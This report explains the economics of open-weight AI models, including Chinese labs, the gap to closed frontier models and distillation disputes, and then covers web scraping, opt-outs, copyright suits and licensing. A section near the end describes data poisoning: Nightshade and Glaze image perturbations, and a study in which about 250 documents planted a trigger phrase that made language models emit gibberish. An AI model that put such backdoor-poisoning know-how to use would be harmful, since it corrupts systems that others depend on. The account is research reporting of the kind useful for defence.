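A different motive applies to companies that sell something people use along with a model, which economists call a complement. Suppose a business pays $3 for the model and $2 for computing on each job. If the model becomes free, the job costs $2, so more jobs become worth doing and whoever rents out the computers sells more. Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models benefit the company by driving demand for computing. Its cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to September 2025, although nobody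 has shown how much of that came from people using free Qwen models. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, had little to lose from free models. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. He also complained of years spent building apps under Apple's rules and did not want to depend on another company's platform again.

Users have their own reasons to prefer weights they can download. The provider of a closed model can raise its price, change it or cut customers off, as has happened to Chinese developers. OpenAI does not sell directly to users in China, and Anthropic has estimated that cutting off Chinese use cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, according to *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk. No one can revoke weights already on a customer's own server.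 But the customer still depends on the developer for improvements, so this independence is worth less each time a better model appears.

Governments want the same protection for their countries. Luong describes Beijing's support for open models as part of a long effort to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary software, including operating systems and development platforms. China's 2017 AI plan already promoted open-source platforms, and the five-year plan adopted in 2021 encouraged open-source communities, so the policy came before the chip rules. Its effect is disputed. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) judged in late 2025 that government support had played a substantial role but was not the sole cause of success. ChinaTalk's contributors argue that officials adopted the language of open source but never provided the money.

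Some analysts add a fifth motive, a shortage of chips for serving users. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) argues that publishing the weights lets other companies supply the computers. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this as a general explanation. Alibaba has the most chips in China and has released the most open models, while smaller companies with fewer chips often tried to keep theirs closed at first. Meta had as many chips as it could buy when it released Llama. Their comparison shows that scarcity cannot be the main motive across the industry, but it does not rule out scarcity as one of Moonshot's reasons in July 2026.

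### Did American restrictions push China toward openness?

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), first posted in June, studies the behavior of software developers by counting forks on the code-sharing site GitHub. A fork is a personal copy of a project that a developer makes in order to adapt it. The study compares forks per project in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the first chip rule that October, its expansion in October 2023 and a further revision in December 2024.

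Weekly forks of projects related to large language models rose by an average of 0.143 per project among developers the study associates with China, and by 0.012 among those it associates with the United States. The difference, 0.131, amounts to one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks. To check that Chinese developers had not simply become more active on GitHub in general, the researchers also made a second comparison:

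effect = (Chinese change − US change in AI projects) − (Chinese change − US change in other projects)

The 0.131 is only the first bracketed term in the calculation. The researchers plotted the full calculation week by week and reported that the divergence was greatest around the rules that directly restricted chips.

The study uses a weak method to tell the countries apart, assigning forks made at or before hour 17 of the day to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub records times in universal time, so the "Chinese" hours would also include the entire European working day and the morning in New York. Such errors would usually blur a real difference between the two countries, but they also mean some of the measured rise could come from developers in neither.

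A larger difficulty is that open-weight models came out within weeks of the policy changes. The image generator Stable Diffusion became free to download 13 days after the CHIPS Act became law, and DeepSeek released V3 24 days after the December 2024 revision. Launches like these bring a rush of forks to AI projects but not to other software, so the second bracket does not remove their effect. If Chinese developers were more interested in V3 than Americans were, the study would attribute that interest to the export rule.

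China's National Day holiday could also matter. The researchers measure every change from the week before the event, and the holiday covered almost all of the seven days before the October 2022 rule. Forks would probably have risen the following week even without the rule. Other software should show the same rebound, but it would be larger for AI projects that normally attract more forks.

Even a perfect comparison would measure how eagerly developers copy open software, and would not show that a rule led Alibaba or DeepSeek to publish any weights. A developer in Shanghai who forks Meta's Llama counts toward the Chinese rise as much as one who forks Qwen. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations, and the evidence supports no more than that. Their finding that Chinese papers on computing efficiency multiplied after 2022 is limited in a similar way, because it counts papers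 and China was publishing more AI papers of every kind.

Counts of models show the same growth but not its cause. In Luong's tally, based on Epoch AI data, the cumulative number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622.

### How far behind, and how widely used

The delay between closed models and comparable open ones has shortened. Meta offered researchers a model of GPT-3's size almost two years after GPT-3 came out, and it released Llama 3.1, which was at least as good as GPT-4, 16 months after GPT-4. Since then the delay has usually been a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's delay from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks to the day the open model's weights became public.

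| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

R1 was 130 days behind o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind GPT-5.5. The lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind by December 3 only because 29 days had passed.

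Epoch AI uses a different index and gets a similar result. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its earlier estimate was three months and about seven points, and Epoch AI says in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored above 153. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

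In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, expects them to remain in perpetual catch-up but warns that a single average gap can hide which abilities they have acquired. In cybersecurity, for example, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model for this work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

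The practical usefulness of open models has changed more than the number of months they trail closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody did economically valuable work with R1, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's commercial success. Businesses will use a model four months behind the frontier if frontier models can do a programmer's job, but not if frontier models can do little.

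The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China concluded that American companies, from startups to the Fortune 500, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and close to the best American ones in quality. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began the investigation in April 2026 and published the results on November 20.

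IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

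Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so a forecaster who tracked only revenue would conclude that Chinese models had barely entered the American market. But the committees chose companies they already knew or suspected were using Chinese models, so the three cases do not show how common the practice is. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a broader measure from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models. Chinese open models accounted for 1.2% of its usage in late 2024 and nearly 30% a year later. However, OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, so they are a poor guide to large companies with long contracts.

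Price is the main attraction of open-weight models. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on a widely used index of model quality, but Kimi cost about $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 about $4.81, by Luong's figures. Cheap alternatives could eventually deprive closed laboratories of the income that pays for their next models, which Kotasthane and colleagues regard as one purpose of the Chinese strategy. There was little sign of such a loss by August 2026, when Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion.

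### Restricting distillation

The leading laboratories could not stop rivals from releasing weights, but they could try to make those weights harder to produce by restricting distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a leader's paid service and trains its own model to give similar answers. If the answers include worked reasoning, the model can learn the method as well as the conclusion. Closed laboratories generally forbid customers to build competing models this way. Meta, by contrast, changed its license in July 2024 to let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models.

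OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in early 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic described distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, said the company had built an internal platform to distill American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and had switched among several access methods to avoid detection.

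The laboratories have responded by restricting what rivals can collect. OpenAI has hidden its reasoning models' full chains of thought from users since it introduced the models in 2024, partly for competitive reasons. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to Congress in April, reported that American companies had begun to share information about suspicious accounts. Sharing can help because the operators spread their requests over networks of accounts that may look harmless to any single company.

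It is hard to say how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress depends on distillation. Chan thinks it can improve a model only to a limited extent and cannot explain all of their success, since they have also published innovations that American researchers recognize as genuine. The timing of Kimi K3 also suggests that distillation played a limited role. Raschka dates Fable 5's public release to June 9, 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3. By then Moonshot was probably near the end of training the 2.8-trillion-parameter model, so Fable could have influenced the final stages of training but hardly all of it. Moonshot may also have distilled earlier models. K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, although it could have learned to do so from the many Claude conversations on the public web.

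If restrictions on distillation were working well, open models should fall further behind. The gap measured by Epoch AI grew from three months to four, but that is a small change with several possible causes, and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived in November with the shortest lag in Raschka's table. The restrictions may matter more once laboratories release models they began training after the restrictions were in place.

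### Chinese laboratories withhold some models

Releasing open models has also led some companies to keep newer ones closed. In early April 2026, ChinaTalk's contributors reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as services on its own cloud, and that Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed. They explained that Chinese laboratories have far less capital than American ones, that investors' enthusiasm for free models had faded, and that the goodwill earned by open releases does not cover the cost of chips.

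The article may have made too much of a few releases. Alibaba had already kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025, so the change began earlier than the headline implied. It was also less complete, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 in the same month as the article and those of Kimi K3 in July. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 later became the strongest open model for cybersecurity. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2026) thought Chinese companies would mix open and closed releases, which fits what they did over the rest of the year.

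Developers can also restrict use through the license. The House committees found that new terms require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A free release then serves as a trial for customers who will pay once they have built a business on the model.

China may also restrict access to its models. In July, its Ministry of Commerce discussed with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance whether to limit overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones, according to Fortune (2026). Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon. They argue that restrictions make sense only after a few large companies dominate the Chinese market, foreign customers find it costly to leave Chinese clouds, and other countries' free models are already holding down American prices. They expect gradual limits to begin around late 2028, perhaps with a delay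 of some months before foreigners can download a new model. They note that Beijing never restricted solar panel exports, because its manufacturers depended on selling abroad.

### Proposals to keep Chinese models out

American officials are also moving to restrict Chinese models. The House chairs made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairs also want an American open-weight initiative and an inventory of the models inside a product, similar to a list of ingredients. In 2025 the Trump administration considered making American companies that host Chinese models accept liability for security breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and limits on government purchases were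 still under negotiation in August 2026.

Model weights are hard to keep out, as the chairs acknowledge. A company can download a model once, adapt it and rename it, and a later buyer may never learn where it came from. A federal rule would work mainly by making contractors careful, so its effect would depend on how many companies want government business. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes admitting any model that passes safety tests, whatever its country of origin. This would avoid some of the difficulty, but someone would still have to identify each model.

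Raschka's comparison gives a rough idea of what users would lose under a ban. On December 3 the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, and the best Chinese one was 93 days behind. A contractor who had to switch from Kimi to Ergo would lose about three months of progress, or could pay for a closed model. The gap also gives American companies a reason to release better open models, and a ban on Chinese models would strengthen that reason by removing their strongest competitors from part of the market.

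### Opposition, or the strategy of whoever is behind?

These companies behaved much like other businesses that trail a strong leader, and few set out to resist closed AI on principle. In 1998 Netscape opened the code of its web browser while it was losing ground to Microsoft, and Google later gave Android to phone makers that needed an answer to the iPhone. AI companies have also changed course as their positions changed. Meta released Llama's weights while it trailed its rivals, then kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, when the model scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index against roughly 158 for the best closed model available. Mistral won attention with free models in 2023 and began selling a stronger closed one a few months later. OpenAI gave away only a model well below its best.

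Alibaba, however, closed Qwen3.6-Plus while the model was about nine points behind the frontier, so being behind was not enough to keep it open. A follower also has to be able to afford to give its models away, through a rich parent company, patient investors or a product that free models help to sell.

Releasing open weights can be an ordinary commercial strategy and still be a reaction to closed models. Publishing a second-best model attracts attention only because the best ones are sold rather than released, and in some cases the people involved have said what they were responding to. EleutherAI formed to replace GPT-3, and Altman changed his mind days after R1 came out. The Chinese case is less certain, because Alibaba's cloud business and Beijing's older open-source policy would have favored free models even without American secrecy or export controls.

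The best closed models have so far kept improving despite competition from open-weight models, which follow a few months later at lower prices and under the control of whoever downloads them. A forecaster can reasonably expect that gap to last for some time, since it has stayed between roughly two and six months even as the leading company has changed several times. The share of users who rely on open models is much harder to extrapolate because it depends on a handful of companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to train, and Meta has already shown how quickly one of them can stop.

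## Web scraping and the responses of publishers and artists

Both closed and open AI labs trained their models on text and images from the web, usually without asking or paying the people who had posted them. After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, many of those people objected. Some blocked the crawlers that copied their pages, others sued or sold licenses, and a few artists altered their images so that models trained on them would learn the wrong thing.

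### How the web became training data

A crawler is a program that requests a web page, saves a copy and follows its links to more pages. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s. The nonprofit Common Crawl has archived the web since 2008 and lets anyone download the results, so many AI developers did not need to run their own crawlers. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) describes Common Crawl as a routine source of text for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. About 60% of OpenAI's training text for GPT-3 came from filtered Common Crawl pages, and most of the rest came from books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The German nonprofit LAION extracted 5.85 billion image links with their captions from the same archive, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on images from part of that list.

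Website owners had tolerated search crawlers because search engines sent visitors back. A chatbot that answers from a copied page sends far fewer. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, calculated in mid-2025 that Anthropic's crawlers requested nearly 71,000 pages for every visitor that Claude sent to a site. The figure leaves out visitors from mobile apps, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, but even after a large correction, sites would get far fewer visitors per page crawled than they get from search engines. Writers and illustrators also complained that a model could imitate their work and compete with it.

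### Asking crawlers to stay away

The easiest way to object to scraping is to edit robots.txt, a file that a website keeps at a fixed address. It names crawlers and lists the parts of the site each should avoid. The convention dates from 1994. Compliance is voluntary, because the server will still send any page a crawler requests. The current technical standard states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) notes.

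OpenAI announced its training crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023 and told site owners how to block it using their robots.txt file. OpenAI and Anthropic now use different names for their training and search crawlers, so a site can ask to be left out of training and still appear in chatbot answers. In the European Union, robots.txt also has legal weight. A 2019 directive allows companies to mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such opt-outs.

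*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad audit of these refusals. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that traces where AI datasets come from, examined the websites behind three widely used text collections. By April 2024, restrictions covered roughly 5% to 7% of the text, and website owners had added most of them within about a year.

Later counts vary widely with the choice of sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, read the files of the million most popular websites. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in Germany and four Central European countries, and drew a random sample from Slovakia's official domain register. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of how often firms appear in AI answers, sampled startups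 funded by Y Combinator.

| Sites | Date | Share restricting AI crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Top news sites in ten countries | End of 2023 | 48% (OpenAI's crawlers) |
| The 2,000 sites supplying the most training text | 2024 | 26.5% |
| Random sites from the same collections | 2024 | 3.4% |
| One million most popular sites | August–September 2025 | 10.6% (GPTBot) |
| German sites | October 2026 | 0.7% |
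| Czech sites | October 2026 | 3.8% |
| Slovak sites, random sample | October 2026 | 4.3% |
| Y Combinator startups | October 2026 | 3.2% (training crawlers) |

The rows cover different sites, so they do not form a trend, but they do show that refusal is most common where the text is most valuable. Lawenda found that sites on a popularity ranking opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as unranked ones, depending on the country. He also cites a study in which 60% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of sites that spread misinformation. A developer who obeys every request therefore loses a larger share of good text than of bad. Startups, by contrast, want their websites to attract attention, and only three of the 569 startup sites that Mehri and colleagues could read blocked an AI search crawler.

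Many opt-outs are set by a hosting company rather than by the site's owner. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, added an opt-out line to its customers' files in August or September 2026, and the line stays unless the shopkeeper changes it. This template produces 78% of Czech opt-outs, and Lawenda calculates that the Czech rate would be 0.84% without it. Across the platforms he studied, an opt-out that is on by default reaches 60% to 95% of sites, while one that owners must switch on reaches 2.1% at most. Opt-outs can therefore jump in a single month when one company changes a setting, and a smooth curve fitted to earlier counts would not predict the jump. European courts have not settled whether a platform's default counts as the owner's choice, so developers might be free to ignore a large share of these opt-outs.

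### Blocking and charging at the network

Cloudflare can block crawlers rather than just ask them to stay away, because visitors reach its customers' sites through its network. It does not deliver pages to crawlers that it recognizes and the customer wants to keep out. Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. These blocks do not appear in robots.txt, so the table understates how many sites refuse AI crawlers.

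In the same month, Cloudflare began testing a system called pay per crawl, which lets a site owner set a price per request. A crawler that requests a page receives a code meaning "payment required", along with the price, and can repeat the request with an agreement to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site owner. The system works only if crawlers identify themselves honestly and developers cannot get the same page elsewhere, and neither is guaranteed. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser to reach sites that had blocked it. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

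Two experiments tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt when nothing enforces it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) monitored test websites for six months. Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited, and seven of them obeyed robots.txt, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, downloaded the file but ignored its rules. The study also tested 23 crawlers that outside companies had built for AI assistants, and 20 never fetched the file. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim et al., 2025) gave bots progressively stricter rules, from a request to slow down to a request to take nothing, and found that compliance fell as the rules tightened.

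### What the refusals cost a model

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the damage directly. They took FineWeb-Edu, a large public collection of educational web text, and removed every document from a site that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the text by 8%. They then trained identical models on the full and reduced collections and compared them:

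compliance gap = score after training on all text − score after training on permitted text

Averaged over ten standard tests, the model trained on everything scored 42.5 and the one trained on permitted text scored 42.8, a difference that is probably noise. Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news publishers as well, another 4% of the text, and the model trained on the remaining text scored 42.6. They think the news was still in the collection because other sites had republished it. The share of documents containing a passage that matched the *New York Times* fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

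The model trained on permitted text lagged further behind on facts from tables and lists and on spotting claims that someone had altered to mislead it. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues added the withheld documents to a model trained on permitted text, one field at a time, late in training. The medical documents helped noticeably.

These models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the tests may have been too hard for them to reveal much. Both scored 32% on MMLU, an exam with four choices per question, where guessing would give 25%. Scores this close to chance leave little room to detect lost knowledge. A much larger model can absorb the rare facts that specialist publishers supply, so the finding of no general harm may not apply to frontier models.

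Blocking crawlers also does not remove copies they have already made. Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt at the time of each crawl, so its archive still holds pages from sites that have since blocked crawling. Fan and colleagues removed those pages, but a developer who keeps them loses only text published after the block.

### Lawsuits

American copyright law allows some copying without permission under the fair use doctrine. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. AI developers argue that a model learns from works rather than reproducing them. Publishers reply that developers are copying works without a license and using them to build competing products.

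Novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. He also found that the company had acted lawfully when it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and owners had claimed 91% of them by the time of the approval.

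Anthropic had won the argument about training, but it still faced a small risk of ruin. It removed that risk by settling for roughly four times the minimum damages. American law lets a copyright owner claim between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work without proving any loss. For 482,000 books, that comes to between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue had just passed $5 billion at the time.

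Other courts have split. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another San Francisco judge ruled for Meta, but only because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence of market harm, and he thought better-prepared plaintiffs would often win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* says each ruling was limited to the facts of its case. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorized song lyrics. That month, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not themselves an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it.

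In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for a publisher in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). ROSS Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine for judges' opinions that would understand plain questions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, many with questions drawn from the short summaries that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. The judges found that using the summaries was not fair use, because ROSS used them for much the same purpose as Westlaw and meant to compete directly with it. The ruling covers 2,243 summaries and a system that generated no text of its own. A chatbot's developer can argue that its purpose is further from a newspaper's, though a newspaper can answer that readers now get their news from the chatbot. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania,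 New Jersey and Delaware but not in New York, where the largest case is pending.

That case combines suits by the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The US government sided with the AI companies (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). News publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At the minimum of $750 per work, a complete loss would cost the defendants $8.1 billion, though a court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work, which would make the total far lower.

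New claims keep coming. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight more AI copyright suits in that month alone.

### How a free input acquired a price

A developer that expects to win every lawsuit has no reason to pay for text it can copy. One that might lose will pay something, up to a limit:

highest acceptable fee = (chance of losing × damages) + legal costs saved + value of better access

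If a developer expects to owe $3,000 a book if it loses in court, and thinks it has a one-in-five chance of losing, the legal risk adds $600 to the expected cost of each book. Alsup's ruling made pirated books very expensive to use, but it brought the cost of training on purchased books close to the price of the book plus scanning.

Reported prices are far from uniform. The sums below come from press reports rather than published contracts.

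| Seller and buyer | Year | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| News Corp and OpenAI | 2024 | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, shared with the author |
| *New York Times* and Amazon | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

The best-known AI licensing deals are poor guides to what an ordinary publisher can expect. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the small Australian publisher Man of Many, told AdNews in *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that News Corp's agreement was an exception that other publishers were mistaking for a baseline.

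Some publishers have tried to bargain together. The New York Times, Agence France-Presse and *The Economist* were among more than 40 that joined SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI firms use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). Yahoo became the first customer of a collective license that splits payments according to use, so an article that a chatbot only uses to check a fact may earn less than one it displays (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

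Litigation also works as negotiation. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its suit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. Tobitt (2026) added the deal to *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, a running list of publishers that have sued AI companies, signed deals with them, or both.

Permission to train models is becoming less common in publishers' AI licensing deals, according to Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 deals by September 2026 (The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026)). A model can learn from an archive once, but chatbots need current news every day. Legal risk also gives AI companies more reason to license content for answers than for training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Judge Stein that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably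 was not. However, Google is reportedly seeking wider permissions that would include training (MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026)). Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, signed a multi-year deal with Meta in the autumn (Davies, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (2026)).

Each deal can also affect later court cases. Fair use depends partly on whether copying harms a market, and paid licenses are evidence that a market exists. Developers who pay to avoid one lawsuit may therefore strengthen the case against them in the next. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the New York case, Sag (2026) argues that judges should reject this evidence, because licenses bought for access or to avoid litigation do not establish a broader market, and because nobody could license content at the scale of the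 internet. Negotiating for one hour with each of the 45,837 sites that opted out in Lawenda's crawl would take about 23 working years, and those sites are only a small part of the web in five countries. A collective license is the publishers' best answer to the objection about scale, so its success would matter in court as well as for the fees it raises.

### Poisoned images and text

Artists have less bargaining power than newspapers, and some turned to software that makes their images harmful to AI models trained on them. Researchers at the University of Chicago built two such tools. They released Glaze in March 2023, published a paper on Nightshade that October and released the tool in January 2024.

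Glaze protects an artist's style by changing images in ways that people barely notice but that cause a model to learn a different style, so a model trained to imitate a particular illustrator produces poor imitations. In its developers' own tests, which involved more than 1,100 artists, Glaze disrupted over 92% of ordinary attempts at imitation and over 85% of attempts that used countermeasures.

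Nightshade alters images so that a model trained on them learns to associate a caption with the wrong subject. A few altered images can matter even in a training set of billions, because any single subject appears in only a small share of them. Fewer than 100 could corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open image model of the time, produced for a particular prompt, and the damage spread to related subjects. *Nightshade* (2023) explains that the aim is to encourage developers to negotiate licenses by making unlicensed images riskier to use.

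Countermeasures have weakened both tools. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando et al., 2024) found that simple, widely available image processing was enough to restore convincing imitation. In 2025 another group presented LightShed, which detected nearly all images treated with Nightshade and removed much of the protection. Artists are at a disadvantage because they cannot update a picture that someone has already downloaded, while a developer can try new countermeasures on it years later. There is little public evidence that poisoning has damaged a commercial image model, although developers would have little reason to disclose such damage.

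Attackers may have more of an advantage with text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up around 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or one in about 620,000.

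By design, the poisoned models produced gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase and otherwise behaved normally. Nobody has shown that the same number would be enough for a model hundreds of times larger or for more harmful behavior. Publishers gain nothing from a hidden phrase that makes someone else's chatbot misbehave. The finding matters to their dispute mainly because collecting more of the web does not dilute malicious text, which gives developers a security reason to prefer sources whose origins they know, such as licensed archives.

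### What developers used instead

Developers had already begun to rely less on raw web text, partly because some forecasters expected the supply of human writing to run out. Filtering helps them get more value from the text they have. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built FineWeb-Edu by scoring web pages for educational value and keeping about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. A developer that loses 8% of such a selection can lower the cutoff score slightly and replace the lost text with somewhat worse pages.

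Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. Microsoft reported that it made up 40% of the pretraining mix for Phi-4, a small model released in December 2024, and that rewritten web pages made up another 15%. Synthetic exercises can be cleaner and better ordered than web text. But Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output gradually lose rare cases, a problem called model collapse. Later work found that keeping human text in the mix prevents much of it. Developers who use synthetic data still depend on publishers, because the model that writes it learned to write from publishers' text.

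Reinforcement learning, the reward-based method behind DeepSeek's R1, depends even less on scraped text, because the model learns from its own attempts rather than from new prose. It works best in mathematics and programming. Where no program can grade the answers, developers pay people to grade them.

AI laboratories now pay for specialists to write problems, solutions and grading rules. Mercor, which recruits these specialists, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. At that rate, about five weeks of payments equal what News Corp reportedly receives from OpenAI in a year. Publishers' resistance probably explains little of this spending. Web pages rarely show an expert's reasoning step by step, so laboratories would have wanted this work even if every site had stayed open to scraping.

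### Speed, cost and who can pay

The leading models show no clear slowdown. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 32 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when almost all of the blocking occurred. The index cannot show whether scores would have risen faster with unrestricted text, but the small gap that Fan and colleagues found and the many substitutes for blocked text suggest a minor effect. Medicine is the most plausible exception, because a few large publishers control its best text.

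The responses of publishers and artists raised AI companies' costs, but with a delay. Sites began refusing GPTBot within weeks of its announcement, while the first very large payment came almost three years after ChatGPT's release. These costs then shrank quickly relative to revenue as the companies grew. Anthropic's settlement equaled about three and a half months of its revenue when the company agreed to it, but only about eight days of revenue at its August 2026 rate of $65 billion a year.

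Smaller firms cannot absorb such costs as easily, because a training license costs the same however many customers the model has. Twenty agreements the size of News Corp's would cost $1 billion a year, or $1 per user for a service with a billion users and $100 per user for one with ten million. ROSS shut down in early 2021, before losing its appeal, saying that the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money.

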